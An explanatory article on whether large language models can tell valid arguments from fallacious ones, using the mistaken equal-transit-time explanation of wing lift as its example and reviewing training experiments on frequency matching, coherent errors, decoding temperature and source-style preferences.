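# Whether large language models can tell valid arguments from fallacious ones

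## The question and the aeroplane wing example

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, such as web pages, books, scientific papers and forum threads. On many questions, that writing contains both a good argument for the right answer and a popular but bad argument for a wrong one. Researchers disagree about whether a model learns from this material to tell good arguments from bad, or learns only to continue whichever argument the text in front of it has started.

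The lift of an aeroplane wing is a convenient example for this question. Textbooks, television programmes and pilots' manuals have spread a mistaken explanation of it for decades, while other texts explain it correctly and some were written mainly to rebut the mistake. Wind-tunnel footage settles the disputed step. Language models have given the mistaken explanation in public, including once during the launch of a flagship product.

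### How a model learns, and what a prompt does

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The training program compares this prediction with the token that did come next, then nudges the model's internal numbers, its parameters, so that the real token would have got a slightly higher probability. Over trillions of tokens this amounts to making the following quantity as small as possible:

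L = −Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1})

Here x_t is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given the tokens before it. The formula has no term for truth, so it scores tokens from correct and fallacious accounts of lift in the same way.

Post-training then shapes how the model answers. Developers supply example answers, collect human ratings, or run automatic checks, such as comparing a sum with its known result. They use these to adjust the parameters so that better answers become more likely. This stage can train for correctness directly, but only as far as the raters or checks can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

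A prompt is the text that someone gives a trained model when using it. It changes the context from which the model predicts, but not the model's parameters. For example, the heading of a school worksheet and the opening of an engineering exam make different sorts of explanation likely. The same model can therefore give opposite explanations under two prompts, so any single answer is evidence about the model and the prompt together.

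### Valid, sound and plausible

People call an argument good for several different qualities, and an argument can have one without the others. It is easy to measure one quality and cite the result as evidence of another.

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, whatever the premises say. "All birds are fish; sparrows are birds; so sparrows are fish" is valid. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All mammals breathe air; whales are mammals; so whales breathe air" is sound. A statement is plausible if it fits what people know or believe about the world, whether or not an argument supports it. For example, it is plausible that the bigger of two suitcases is heavier, but this is often false. An argument is persuasive if it convinces its audience, which it can do without being valid or sound.

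A formal fallacy is an argument that is invalid because of its logical form. The usual example is "If it rained, the street is wet; the street is wet; so it rained." A burst pipe would also wet the street, and every argument of this form has the same flaw. An informal fallacy fails because of its content or how it is used. For example, "Feathers are light; nothing light is dark; so no feather is dark" uses "light" in two different senses. Other informal fallacies include attacking a distorted version of an opponent's view (a straw man) and taking a false premise for granted, which is the mistake in the wing explanation.

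### The equal-transit-time explanation

The mistaken account runs like this:

1. The upper surface of a wing is longer from front to back than the lower surface.
2. Air that parts at the front of the wing must meet again at the trailing edge (the back), so the upper and lower streams take the same time.
3. The upper stream covers more distance in that time, so it moves faster.
4. Faster-moving air has lower pressure, by a principle named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli.
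5. So the pressure above the wing is lower than the pressure below, and the difference pushes the wing up.

Step 2 fails because nothing makes the two streams meet again. In *How do wings work?* (2003), Holger Babinsky, an aerodynamicist at Cambridge, describes testing this with smoke. He released a line of smoke upstream of a lifting wing section in a wind tunnel and filmed it as the wing split it in two. By the time the smoke had passed the wing, the upper part was clearly ahead of the lower part. The upper air arrives first even when its path is longer.

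Step 1 is also shaky, though the argument could still hold for some wings. NASA's teaching page *Equal Transit Theory Interactive* points out that a paper aeroplane flies with a flat wing whose surfaces are equal. Some modern low-drag wings have a longer lower surface, as does an ordinary wing when the aeroplane flies upside down. Babinsky's example is a sail, which is a vertical wing with sides of practically equal length.

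The theory also gets the amount of lift wrong. Suppose the upper surface is 2 per cent longer than the lower and the air below moves at 60 metres per second. For both streams to arrive at the same time, the air above must move at 61.2 metres per second. With air at 1.2 kilograms per cubic metre, Bernoulli's equation gives a pressure difference of ½ × 1.2 × (61.2² − 60²), or about 87 pascals, which can support about 9 kilograms per square metre of wing. Even a light aircraft needs several times that. According to NASA, the real upper flow is much faster than equal timing would require, and the theory predicts much too little lift.

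Much of the explanation is nevertheless right, which is part of its appeal. The air above a lifting wing moves faster, its pressure is lower, and the pressure difference holds the aeroplane up. Bernoulli's equation also applies. It states that p + ½ρv² stays constant along a streamline, the path that a bit of air follows, where p is pressure, ρ density and v speed. Popular accounts tend to skip the condition that two different streamlines can be compared only if they start in the same state, as they do when a wing meets undisturbed air. In the classroom trick of blowing over a sheet of paper to make it rise, they don't, because the moving air comes from someone's lungs. Babinsky shows the problem by hanging a straight sheet vertically and blowing down one side, which does not move the paper.

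The curvature of the flow replaces step 2. Air that follows a curved path needs a force towards the inside of the curve, and only a pressure difference can supply it. For a path with radius of curvature R, the pressure rises outwards at the rate dp/dn = ρv²/R, where n is distance away from the centre of the curve. Far above a wing, the air is at ordinary atmospheric pressure. Closer to the wing, the streamlines bend over it more and more tightly, and the pressure falls all the way to the upper surface. Below a thin curved wing, the pressure rises from atmospheric as the air gets closer to the lower surface. The pressure difference between the two surfaces produces lift, and this explanation does not depend on their lengths.

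Lift can also be explained in terms of momentum. The wing turns the passing air downwards, and by Newton's third law the air pushes the wing up. This account and the pressure account describe the same force, though people often treat them as rivals. The wing and the air push on each other through pressure, and that push turns the air downwards. NASA's *Bernoulli and Newton* calls both accounts correct and attributes the dispute to misapplied equations and oversimplified descriptions.

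### A valid argument with a false premise

The conclusion of the mistaken explanation follows from steps 1, 2 and 4. Similarly, if two walkers leave a gate together and reach the next village together, the one who took the longer path walked faster. The argument about the walkers is sound, and it has the same form as the argument that air moves faster over the wing's longer surface. A test of logical form alone would therefore pass both. To catch the error in the wing argument, a reader has to know something about air, or at least ask why the two streams should reach the trailing edge at the same time.

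This affects what an experiment on a language model can establish. A model could sort valid syllogisms from invalid ones perfectly and still give the equal-transit-time explanation, because the explanation's fault is a false premise, which a test of logical form doesn't cover. A model might also reject the explanation because its training text contains many pages that call it a myth, yet be unable to find a false premise in an argument that nobody has debunked.

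People often leave out the faulty step and go straight from "the upper path is longer" to "so the air moves faster". As stated, that argument is invalid. The natural repair is to add the missing premise that the air takes the same time to travel above and below the wing, but that premise is false. Whether the fallacy counts as formal or informal therefore depends somewhat on how charitably the reader interprets the argument, though the repaired version is the fairer one to criticise.

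### More than two sides

Wild (2021), in *On the Origins and Relevance of the Equal Transit Time Fallacy*, traces the premise of equal times to the French mathematician d'Alembert, who in 1744 assumed that vertical slices of a moving fluid stay parallel. In 1752 d'Alembert derived equal timing by applying Newton's laws to an idealised fluid with constant density, no friction and no rotation, and Leonhard Euler confirmed the result independently in 1757. Such a fluid exerts no drag on a body, which is d'Alembert's paradox, and no lift either, so equal timing was derived for a flow in which wings do not work. Babinsky also notes that one can prove there would be no lift if the two streams arrived together.

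Engineers correct the idealised theory by adding circulation, a net flow around the wing that makes the air leave smoothly at the trailing edge. Circulation speeds up the air over the top, so the air above and below no longer takes the same time to pass the wing. Other historians have accused the aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal and the aerodynamicist Ludwig Prandtl of bringing the equal-time idea into modern teaching. Wild finds the evidence circumstantial, because Lilienthal wrote only that the air joins up again behind the body, and Prandtl's diagram, on close inspection, shows the upper flow moving faster.

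A model has no clean choice between the fallacy and its correction, because the writers who correct the fallacy disagree about what should replace it and even about whether there is a dispute. Eastlake (2002), in *An Aerodynamicist's View of Lift, Bernoulli, and Newton*, holds that there is no controversy in aeronautical engineering, since the Bernoulli and Newton approaches are both right in all situations and the choice between them is one of convenience. HyperPhysics' *Bernoulli or Newton's Laws for Lift?*, a physics reference page, agrees that both are correct but describes an extremely active debate that it does not expect to settle. *Clearing certain misconception in the common explanations of the aerodynamic lift* (2018) treats the standard arguments from Bernoulli and from Newton as oversimplified for a real flow.

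Friction is especially hard to account for in explanations of lift. Babinsky leaves it out of his short explanation, then remarks that, strictly speaking, there would be no lift without it, since friction makes the air flow in the pattern it does. Other writers make friction central, or credit the Coandă effect, the tendency of a jet of fluid to cling to a curved surface. Their opponents answer that air also follows a wing in frictionless theory, and that naming the effect doesn't explain it. Wild thinks circulation describes how lift arises but not why, and looks to the full equations of viscous flow for the reason.

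Even official corrections have critics. In *The Flight Physics Concept Inventory*, a doctoral thesis on how students misunderstand flight, Genz (2025) reports that the mathematics of lift is well established but that experts show little consensus on how to interpret it. He criticises NASA's statement that lift depends on an object's shape and how it moves. He allows that the statement isn't quite wrong, but says it will make students who already think only shape matters more confident in that view. Wild, who showed where the fallacy came from, asks whether it might still be useful in low-level teaching, much as schools still teach Newton's gravity after Einstein, but he leaves the question open.

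Training text on wings therefore contains the fallacy, at least two correct accounts that their supporters present as rivals, bad corrections, corrections of those corrections, and a qualified argument for treating the error leniently. It is hard to say how much there is of each. According to the University of Cambridge's *Airflow across a wing*, Babinsky opens his school lectures by giving the wrong explanation and asking who has heard it, and about 95 per cent of the audience raise their hands, while only a handful know that it is wrong. That figure describes schoolchildren at lectures and does not measure the make-up of a training corpus.

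### Recorded answers

In April 2023 the magazine Aerospace America printed highlights of an answer from ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, and invited readers to correct it in 250 words. Paul Bevilaqua, a fellow of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics, had asked how an aeroplane wing generates lift. ChatGPT answered that the wing is curved on top and flat underneath, that air going over the top "must travel a longer distance", and that "as a result" it moves faster and its pressure drops. The printed highlights don't state the usual false premise that air takes the same time to pass above the wing as below it, but nothing else in them explains why a longer distance would mean a higher speed. The answer also described the air as smooth above the wing and turbulent below, which is a separate mistake.

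The columnist Peter Garrison tried much the same thing for the magazine *Flying*, starting his conversation by asking how a wing produces lift. The summary printed with his article, *An Aviation Chat with a Bot*, reports that ChatGPT frequently repeated common misconceptions about aviation and sometimes contradicted itself. A model with one settled wrong theory of flight should not contradict itself, but this evidence comes from a single informal conversation across several topics.

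The better-known case dates from 7 August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, compared using it to talking to "a legitimate PhD level expert in anything", according to Coconote's *GPT-5 Launch Summary*, a transcript of the broadcast. For the first demonstration, a presenter imagined a parent helping a child with middle-school physics. She asked GPT-5 for a quick refresher on the Bernoulli effect and on why aeroplanes are the shape they are. According to another transcript, *LIVE* (2025), she said the prompt was simple enough for GPT-5 to answer without extra thinking time, and she praised the answer's quality. She read out only the general statement that faster-moving fluid has lower pressure and slower-moving fluid higher pressure.

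She did not read the sentence about wings aloud, so its wording cannot be checked against the spoken record, but viewers copied it from the screen. Their copy says that air over the top of the wing has to travel farther in the same amount of time, and therefore moves faster. If the copy is accurate, GPT-5 stated the premise that ChatGPT had left implicit in 2023. Two days after the demonstration, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, reported in *GPT-5* (Marcus, 2025) that a thread on the forum Hacker News had criticised the Bernoulli demonstration in detail, but he did not quote the sentence.

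Some details of the demonstration limit what can be inferred from it. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical description published the same day, describes GPT-5 as a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The presenter said the wing answer came without the extra thinking. Her request also named Bernoulli and was framed as a child's homework, the setting in which people write the fallacy down. She then asked for a detailed explanation with a moving picture. This time GPT-5 took time to think, and she said its written-out reasoning included a reminder to check Bernoulli's principle. The resulting simulation had one control for air speed and another for the wing's angle to the oncoming air. An explanation based on surface length gives no reason why that angle should matter.

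*GPT-5* (Keegan, 2025), a news article largely about the model's mistakes in spelling and geography, mentions the Bernoulli simulation among the impressive demonstrations. Even sceptical readers can miss the flaw in a plausible explanation when its conclusion is true.

These are anecdotes. Each records one answer or one conversation, nobody varied the prompt, and both models are now old.

### The sceptical argument and its rival

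One reading of the wing answers is that they show what language models are. Keegan puts the view briefly: such models predict the most likely next token from their training data, and "they don't know anything". He adds that they do better at mathematics and code because the rules there are stricter and the examples more consistent. On the same reasoning a topic like lift, where the examples conflict, ought to go badly. Set out in full, the sceptical argument is this:

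1. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting text on both sides of a question, fallacious explanations as well as correct ones.
2. Predicting both sides requires no judgment about which side is right.
3. Training leaves a model with only the abilities that its task requires.
4. So the model has no judgment about which side is right, and the prompt decides which side it continues.

Suppose that after a certain kind of opening, a share q of the training texts give the fallacy and the rest give the correct account. If a model assigns the fallacy probability p, its average penalty is −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p), which is smallest when p = q. If seven in ten of these texts contain the fallacy, the best prediction gives it a probability of 70 per cent. This is frequency matching, in which each possible answer gets the probability with which it occurred in training, whether or not it is correct.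 Since q differs between a child's worksheet and an engineering exam, the ideal predictor changes its answer with the setting.

The argument is valid, and premise 1 is close to a description of pretraining, but the other two premises are open to doubt. Premise 2 is less obvious for the full range of text a model has to predict than for essays about wings, because prediction can reward keeping track of the truth. Premise 3 is a strong claim about learning. The conclusion does not follow without it, because an ability that a task does not strictly require may still form if it makes the task easier. Even if the argument holds for pretraining, post-training might add a judgment that pretraining left out.

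The rival hypothesis is that a model forms some judgment of which explanation is right, and that the prompt affects whether its answer reflects that judgment. A physics teacher can write out the equal-transit-time explanation for a quiz on common errors without believing it. On this view, a model able to reject a fallacious explanation may still give it because the context called for the schoolbook version, the model answered too quickly, or a user pressed for it.

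Both hypotheses allow for the recorded wing answers and predict that answers will shift with the prompt, but they differ in other predictions. When the question is neutral and the fallacy is more common than the truth in comparable text, the sceptical argument predicts mostly fallacies, while the rival hypothesis allows the model to give the correct explanation. Another test is to ask related questions, such as what a line of smoke does when it passes the wing, or how an aeroplane flies upside down. If a model has a judgment about the explanation, its answers should be consistent with each other even when the wording hints at the wrong one, whereas if it has none, each answer should follow the text that usually surrounds that question. A newly invented argument with a false premise is a harder test, because there is no existing refutation to continue. If a judgment exists, something inside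 the model should also separate right explanations from wrong ones under prompts that favour either side.

A third possibility is that a model forms a settled judgment and gets it wrong. It would then give the fallacy under every prompt and predict that the smoke arrives together, because it would be applying one false rule consistently. Sceptics rule this out because they deny that the model forms any judgment that could be mistaken. Tufino (2026) found a somewhat similar pattern when testing GPT-5.2 and two of Google's Gemini 3 models on multiple-choice questions about physics concepts. When the models failed, they were highly consistent in choosing the same wrong option, while students' errors spread more widely. However, most of the models' failures came from misreading diagrams rather than from gaps in their physics. A repeated wrong answer can come from a misread picture as easily as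 from a false theory, so related questions are needed to tell which rule produced it.

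## Training on right and wrong answers to the same problem

Ordinary web text is poorly suited to testing for frequency matching, because nobody knows how often each explanation of lift appears in it. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, avoided this problem by generating the training text with a program. His main corpus gives one correct and one wrong worked solution to each mathematical problem, so the two are equally frequent. He trained small models from scratch on this corpus alone, so they could not use authors, textbooks or tone of voice to tell which solutions were correct.

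One training problem asks the model to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands this to 6x + 15 − 4x and gets 2x + 15. In some corpora the program inserted a random slip, so this solution might end at 2x + 11 while the next one went wrong in some other way. In other corpora it produced coherent errors, which are wrong answers that come from applying one false rule consistently, such as multiplying only the first term in a bracket. That rule turns 3(2x + 5) into 6x + 5 and the answer into 2x + 5, and it causes the same mistake in every similar problem.

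A model that matched the frequencies in its training data would give the correct solutions exactly half of the probability. Theory gives no reason to expect better. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show that pretraining can produce errors even from error-free text, and they expect more errors when the text contains some. Krestnikov's experiments test whether models still give the correct solution more than half of the probability.

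### Why one wrong answer is a poor comparison

The usual test shows a trained model a problem with two finished solutions, one right and one wrong, and records which solution the model assigns the higher probability. Pair accuracy is the percentage of problems on which the right solution gets the higher probability. A score above 50 per cent indicates a preference for the truth only if each problem has a single possible wrong answer.

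Suppose half of the training examples for a problem give the correct answer, and the other half are split equally among 12 different errors. A model that matches these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each error 0.5/12, or about 0.04. The correct answer is more probable than any single error, so pair accuracy is 100 per cent, even though the model puts half of its probability on wrong answers and does not favour the correct answer beyond its frequency in training.

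Krestnikov therefore compares the correct answer with all the errors together:

share = p(c) / (p(c) + Σ p(f))

Here p(c) is the probability of the correct completion, and the sum is over every false completion f that the error generator could have produced for that problem. In the example, the share is 0.5 / (0.5 + 12 × 0.0417), or 0.5. It would also be 0.5 if there were only one possible error, with a probability of 0.5. The neutral value for a corpus that is half right and half wrong is therefore 50 per cent, however many forms the errors take.

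Ravfogel and colleagues (2025) use similar arithmetic in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If a text is truthful with probability ρ and otherwise picks one of A possible answers at random, the correct answer has probability ρ + (1 − ρ)/A and each wrong answer has probability (1 − ρ)/A. They are interested in how much better a model predicts once it can infer from earlier sentences whether the text is truthful.

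The summed share requires a complete list of the possible errors, so the experiments use mathematics. Krestnikov tried the same measure on Wikipedia paragraphs with one name swapped for another. Each paragraph had roughly 2,800 possible false versions, and even an 86-million-parameter model trained on unaltered paragraphs put only 5.6 per cent of the counted probability on the true name, where the ideal is 100. The probabilities on false names were individually small, but there were so many that their total far exceeded the probability on the true name.

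### Random errors and coherent errors

With random errors, models with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0 per cent of the probability to the correct answer. The figure was 59.4 per cent on a second corpus, where each problem appears with a right or a wrong solution but not both. On the first corpus, pair accuracy was 87.4 per cent, and the correct answer received 77.6 per cent of the probability when compared only with the one error that the corpus contained. Measured from 50 per cent, those last two figures make the effect look three to four times as large as it is.

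Smaller models showed no such advantage on the first corpus. The share was 18.6 per cent at 3.5 million parameters, 31.6 at 12 million and 44.1 at 26 million, while pair accuracy ranged from 72 to 89 per cent. A model that hasn't learned algebra cannot concentrate its probability on the right answer, so it scores badly even if its training data contained no errors. The low shares therefore do not show a preference for errors. When Krestnikov trained models only on correct solutions, in a related set-up where the ideal score is 100, the largest scored 99.7 and the smallest 64.1. On the second corpus, the advantage appeared in models with 12 million parameters or more.

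The 59 per cent figure needs some care because it leaves out any wrong answer that is not on the list. A model could give the correct answer a probability of 0.5, put 0.35 on the listed errors and put 0.15 on mistakes that the generator never makes. Its share would then be 0.5/0.85, or about 59 per cent, without any preference for the truth. Krestnikov acknowledges that his check on error-free training does not exclude every bias in models trained on contradictions. The effect may be real, but it is small enough for a flaw of this kind to matter.

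The advantage disappeared when the errors were coherent. On the first corpus, the share was between 43.5 and 48.8 per cent at every size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall below 50 to length: the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and a shorter string tends to get a higher probability because fewer factors are multiplied together. On the second corpus, the share was between 49.3 and 49.9 per cent for problems where both solutions had the same length. The models had in effect learned a correct and an incorrect way of expanding a bracket, and nothing in the corpus indicated which was correct.

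The false rules do not have to agree with each other. In one variant, wrong additions were one too high and wrong subtractions two too low, which no single mistaken idea about arithmetic would explain. Pair accuracy in the smallest model was 49.0 per cent, so the correct answers again had no advantage. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each false rule allows only one wrong answer per problem.

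Krestnikov found one exception in a separate series of experiments, which used false rules that stored different numbers of constants. With the simplest rule, which had a single constant, accuracy was 62.6 per cent at 3.5 million parameters and 55.6 per cent at 86 million, and it stayed above 50 per cent at the sizes between. The models partly filtered out this rule even though it was as consistent as the others. Krestnikov leaves open which property of a rule decides the outcome. It would therefore be too strong to conclude that prediction never disfavours a consistent falsehood.

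### Which false answers survive

The paper's title refers to an explanation Krestnikov no longer claims to have shown. Anything that predicts a text well can also compress it, because predictable passages take little space to store. One short rule covers all the correct solutions, but random errors have to be stored one by one. On this account, the truth's advantage should grow as the false system takes longer to describe.

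He designed two experiments to show this, but neither did once he summed over all the errors. One gave the corpus several false rules and assigned them to problems at random. As the number of rules rose from two to ten, pair accuracy climbed from 79.1 to 90.1 per cent, but the correct answer's share against all the errors fell from 47.8 to 38.7 per cent. The other experiment increased the number of constants in a false rule from 1 to 64. In the largest models, the correct answer's advantage over the one error in the corpus grew from 55.6 to 71.8 per cent, but its share against all possible errors fell from 55.6 to 51.3 per cent. In both cases the models had become worse at guessing which error would appear, and the narrower comparison made this look like growing support for the truth.

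In the fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, Krestnikov withdraws three claims he made in the first version, from March 2026: that the preference for truth grows with the description length of the false system, that coherent errors push the correct answer below chance, and that the effect is present at every model size. He still presents compression as his motivation for the work and as one possible interpretation of the results.

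A further experiment points to predictability instead. The false answer to a multiplication was the true product plus an offset from a fixed table of ten numbers, and a digit in the problem determined which offset was used. For example, if the table's entry for 7 were 4, every problem whose selecting digit was 7 would have a false answer 4 too high. A model can learn this pattern. In other corpora the offset depended on several digits, or on all the numbers in the problem at once, which the models never learned. Krestnikov scored all of these against the same list of possible errors, so they differed only in the rule for selecting an error. He tested models of up to 3.08 billion parameters on problems they had not seen in training.

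| How the corpus picks the wrong answer | 418M | 474M | 1.12B | 2.16B | 3.08B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 56.8 | 54.9 | 55.5 | 54.5 | 56.6 |
| By a pattern in all the numbers, never learned | 56.1 | 54.8 | – | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| By two digits, partly learned | 48.6 | 49.2 | – | – | – |
| By one digit, learnable | 44.7 | 43.4 | 43.8 | 43.1 | 43.7 |
| One coherent false rule (scored against that rule's answer) | 50.2 | 49.9 | 49.5 | 50.7 | 49.3 |
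| No wrong answers in training | 97.9 | 97.2 | 98.1 | 96.4 | 99.0 |

The figures are the correct answer's percentage share, and the neutral value is 50, or at most 51.3 after a small correction. The correct answer gained a few points when the models could not predict the error, and lost about as many when they could. Errors that followed a pattern too complicated for the models to learn had the same effect as random errors. Whether an error is coherent therefore depends partly on the learner, and a larger model might find a pattern that a smaller one could not learn.

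The shares near 43 per cent do not establish that the models favoured the false system, because the correct answer still received about 65 per cent at 474 million parameters when compared only with the wrong answer that the digit selected. Combining the two averages gives roughly 43 per cent for the correct answer, 24 for the selected error and a third for other errors. The models had only partly learned the pattern. They may also have been less confident in the multiplication itself, because the corpora being compared contained different problems. Krestnikov cannot distinguish these explanations because he kept only ratios of probabilities and deleted the models.

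Krestnikov ran these experiments alone, with more than 500 training runs on his own computer and on rented or borrowed machines. Many of the results for larger models come from only two runs per condition. The clear results concern formal mathematics. Even a model with 3 billion parameters is far smaller than leading commercial models, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems. The results also depend on the model's design. An older type of model with 413 million parameters scored only 51.2 per cent against random errors, while a newer design of almost the same size scored 56.8 per cent.

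### When one side is more common

All the results so far come from corpora with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. When Krestnikov changed the proportions for coherent errors, the models followed the majority. When 60 per cent of the solutions were false, the models favoured the false answer in 72 per cent of pairs. This rose to 85 per cent when 70 per cent were false, and to 90 per cent when 80 per cent were false. He ran this test only on the smallest models, with 3.5 million parameters.

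Those percentages are shares of problems, not the probabilities the models gave to answers. A model that perfectly matched the frequencies in the 40/60 mix would give the false answer a probability of 0.6 on every problem, so the false answer would be the more probable one in every pair. The models' 72 per cent is therefore not evidence that they exaggerated how common the false answer was. More likely, they had learned both rules imperfectly, and a modest tilt towards the more common rule made the false answer more probable in most pairs.

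Random errors had less influence as a majority. With four random errors for every correct solution, models with 86 million parameters gave the correct answer a share of 36.1 per cent, compared with a neutral share of 20 per cent. With two for every correct solution, the share was 44.9 per cent, compared with a neutral 33.3 per cent. A correct answer in the minority can therefore get more than its neutral share if the errors are scattered, although some of this excess disappears when the right and wrong solutions have the same length.

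Models that start with ordinary pretraining also match frequencies. In *Where Knowledge Collides*, Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026) continued training four existing models, with 1.2 to 4 billion parameters, on biographies of 2,000 invented people. Half of these people had two biographies that disagreed about their university or employer. When completing a sentence about the disputed fact, GPT-2 XL gave the two versions average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other three models split theirs even more evenly. Models trained on only one version gave it a probability between 0.60 and 0.66.

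Small changes in wording decided which version a model gave. Pham and colleagues tried five phrasings of each prompt. For about half of the disputed facts in GPT-2 XL, and about two-thirds in the other models, each version was the top answer to at least one phrasing. They also tracked how predictions formed layer by layer. When GPT-2 XL was trained on conflicting biographies, its predictions grew more certain through most of its 48 layers, just as they did when it was trained on consistent ones, and became uncertain again only in the last eight or so. They found no component that settled such conflicts in general. These results fit the sceptical argument that the prompt decides which side a model continues. But since the people are invented, neither version is true, and a model has no evidence for choosing between them.

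### From probabilities to answers

A model that matches frequencies exactly can still answer correctly almost every time. A program produces the answer by picking tokens using the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks. At temperature τ, the program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, this leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the likelier tokens, and in the limit as τ approaches 0, the program always picks the likeliest token, which is called greedy decoding.

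In the earlier example, the correct answer has a probability of 0.5 and 12 errors share the rest. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the correct answer's chance from 50 to 92 per cent, and greedy decoding always picks it. If a single coherent error has the other half, lowering the temperature doesn't help, because the two answers stay equally likely. If the error is the majority view, with 70 per cent against 30, a temperature of 0.5 raises its chance to 84 per cent.

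Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, describe sampling at low temperature as taking a majority vote among the sources a model learned from. To measure how much this can improve accuracy, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2 on paragraphs by simulated writers, each of whom knew a random part of a fictional world and was wrong about the rest. When 100 writers each got only 20 per cent of the facts right, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the writers' own. The mistakes cancelled out only because each writer made different ones, and Abreu and colleagues note that real non-experts often share misconceptions.

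They also describe a partial remedy. If writers mostly keep to subjects they know, most of the training text on each subject comes from people who are right about it. In a version of the experiment with such writers, the model could be highly accurate even though each writer knew only a small fraction of the whole. So for a shared misconception, it matters whether the people who hold it write about the subject as often as the people who know better.

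Greedy decoding helped Krestnikov's models in the same way. At 86 million parameters, models trained with random errors solved 52.8 per cent of the test problems, compared with 35.5 per cent for those trained with a coherent rule. The gap already appeared at 12 million parameters, where the summed share on his main corpus had shown no preference. High accuracy on questions with scattered wrong answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge between two rival accounts.

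### Style as a tie-breaker

Outside such corpora, conflicting texts usually differ in more than their content. In *Formality is Favored*, an early study of how such differences affect which version a model favours, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) invented 1,000 people and wrote two conflicting sets of facts about each. One set might be in the style of a newspaper and the other in the style of a novel. They trained an existing model, LLaMA 2 with 7 billion parameters, on both sets, then counted how often it gave the newspaper's version the higher probability. Each fact had two versions, so 50 per cent is a fair baseline for a model with no preference.

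Newspaper style won 63.9 per cent of the time against novels and 60.7 per cent against social media posts. Scientific reports did about as well and tied with newspapers. Correct spelling beat poor spelling 59.5 per cent of the time. The effect varied greatly with the kind of fact. Newspapers beat novels on 80 per cent of birth dates but only 55 per cent of employers. Newspapers kept their lead when the test sentences read like a novel, so the effect did not come from matching the style of the question. In Pythia, another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size and reached 77.3 per cent at 6.9 billion parameters.

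Li and colleagues suspected that models treat a text's style as a sign of whether other texts agree with it, and they tested this with invented newspapers. For some people, extra neutral biographies mostly agreed with the newspapers in group A. The model then also leaned towards group A's reports about people for whom neither group had such support. When the biographies supported both groups equally, the model favoured neither. The researchers also reversed the model's original preference for newspapers over novels by having nine out of ten supporting texts agree with the novels.

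A model can therefore learn which kinds of text tend to agree with other text, and apply this to facts about which it has seen only conflicting claims. This helps when most text is right, but would favour the error when most text is wrong. Li and colleagues used invented facts and further trained finished models. They did not run the experiment in pretraining.

Later work finds similar preferences when the conflict is in the prompt. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models two contradictory tables about a fictional person or thing, each with a named source. The models favoured government sources, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media accounts. Repeating the claim from the less trusted source was enough to reverse the preference. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models with strong preferences among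 sources tend to rank them in a similar order, possibly because they learned from much of the same web text. Asking a second model may therefore be a weak check on the first.

### What this suggests about the wing

The equal-transit-time explanation is a single, consistent false rule. Given the lengths of a wing's two surfaces, it always yields the same wrong ratio of air speeds, just as the false bracket rule always yields the same wrong expansion. Krestnikov's results therefore suggest that training on prediction alone would not filter it out, and that a model would give it about as often as comparable texts do. This extrapolates from algebra in small models to prose in very large ones.

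Style is unlikely to help a model choose the correct explanation over the fallacy. Textbooks and pilots' manuals have repeated the fallacy, so it often appears in the formal, well-spelt prose that Li and colleagues' models favoured. Sampling at a low temperature could make the fallacy more likely, because the correct explanation has several versions while the fallacy has essentially one. Suppose 40 per cent of texts give the fallacy, and the other 60 per cent are divided equally between accounts based on curved flow, downward-moving air and circulation. The fallacy would then be the most common single explanation, even though most of the texts are right. This example is simplified, since correct accounts share many of their sentences and a model chooses one token at a time.

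Other features of real text work against the fallacy. Text on wings includes pages that call the fallacy a myth and clues about what kind of author is writing, while the algebra corpora have neither. The equal-time premise also conflicts with other writing about flight, such as descriptions of smoke passing a wing or of aeroplanes flying upside down. In a roughly parallel test, Krestnikov added checks against another area of mathematics to the problems with coherent errors, and pair accuracy at 86 million parameters rose from 51.4 to 60.5 per cent. He did not measure the summed share for this variant, so part of the gain may come from the flaw in pair accuracy.

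In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested larger models on common misconceptions. They used copies of OLMo 3, an openly documented family of models with up to 32 billion parameters, saved at many points during pretraining. In each prompt, they labelled some obviously true and obviously false statements, then asked about a popular misconception or a surprising truth, such as the fact that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that judges statements by how true they sound will fail this test.

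Scores swung during training instead of rising steadily, with some copies of the model going by what was true and others by what sounded true, although scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. Wen and colleagues suspect that shallow and more general ways of answering compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the latest stretch of training data may determine which one the model uses. If so, whether a model accepts the equal-time premise straight after pretraining could depend on when its developers happened to stop. A model with a good score may also have memorised the answer, because a surprising fact about Mercury is just what a list of trivia would contain.

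## How a model learns when to expect truth

In most of the corpora described so far, nothing before a disputed answer indicated whether it would be right or wrong. Ordinary documents often do contain such clues. A web page that has claimed the Moon landings were staged is more likely than an encyclopaedia to add that the Earth is flat. A model can predict the next claim better if it identifies the kind of page, and one way to do this is to detect that the earlier claim was false.

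If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, keeping track of truth improves a model's predictions, even though nobody has labelled the text as true or false. This bears on the second premise of the sceptical argument, that predicting both sides of a question requires no judgment about which side is right.

### The persona hypothesis

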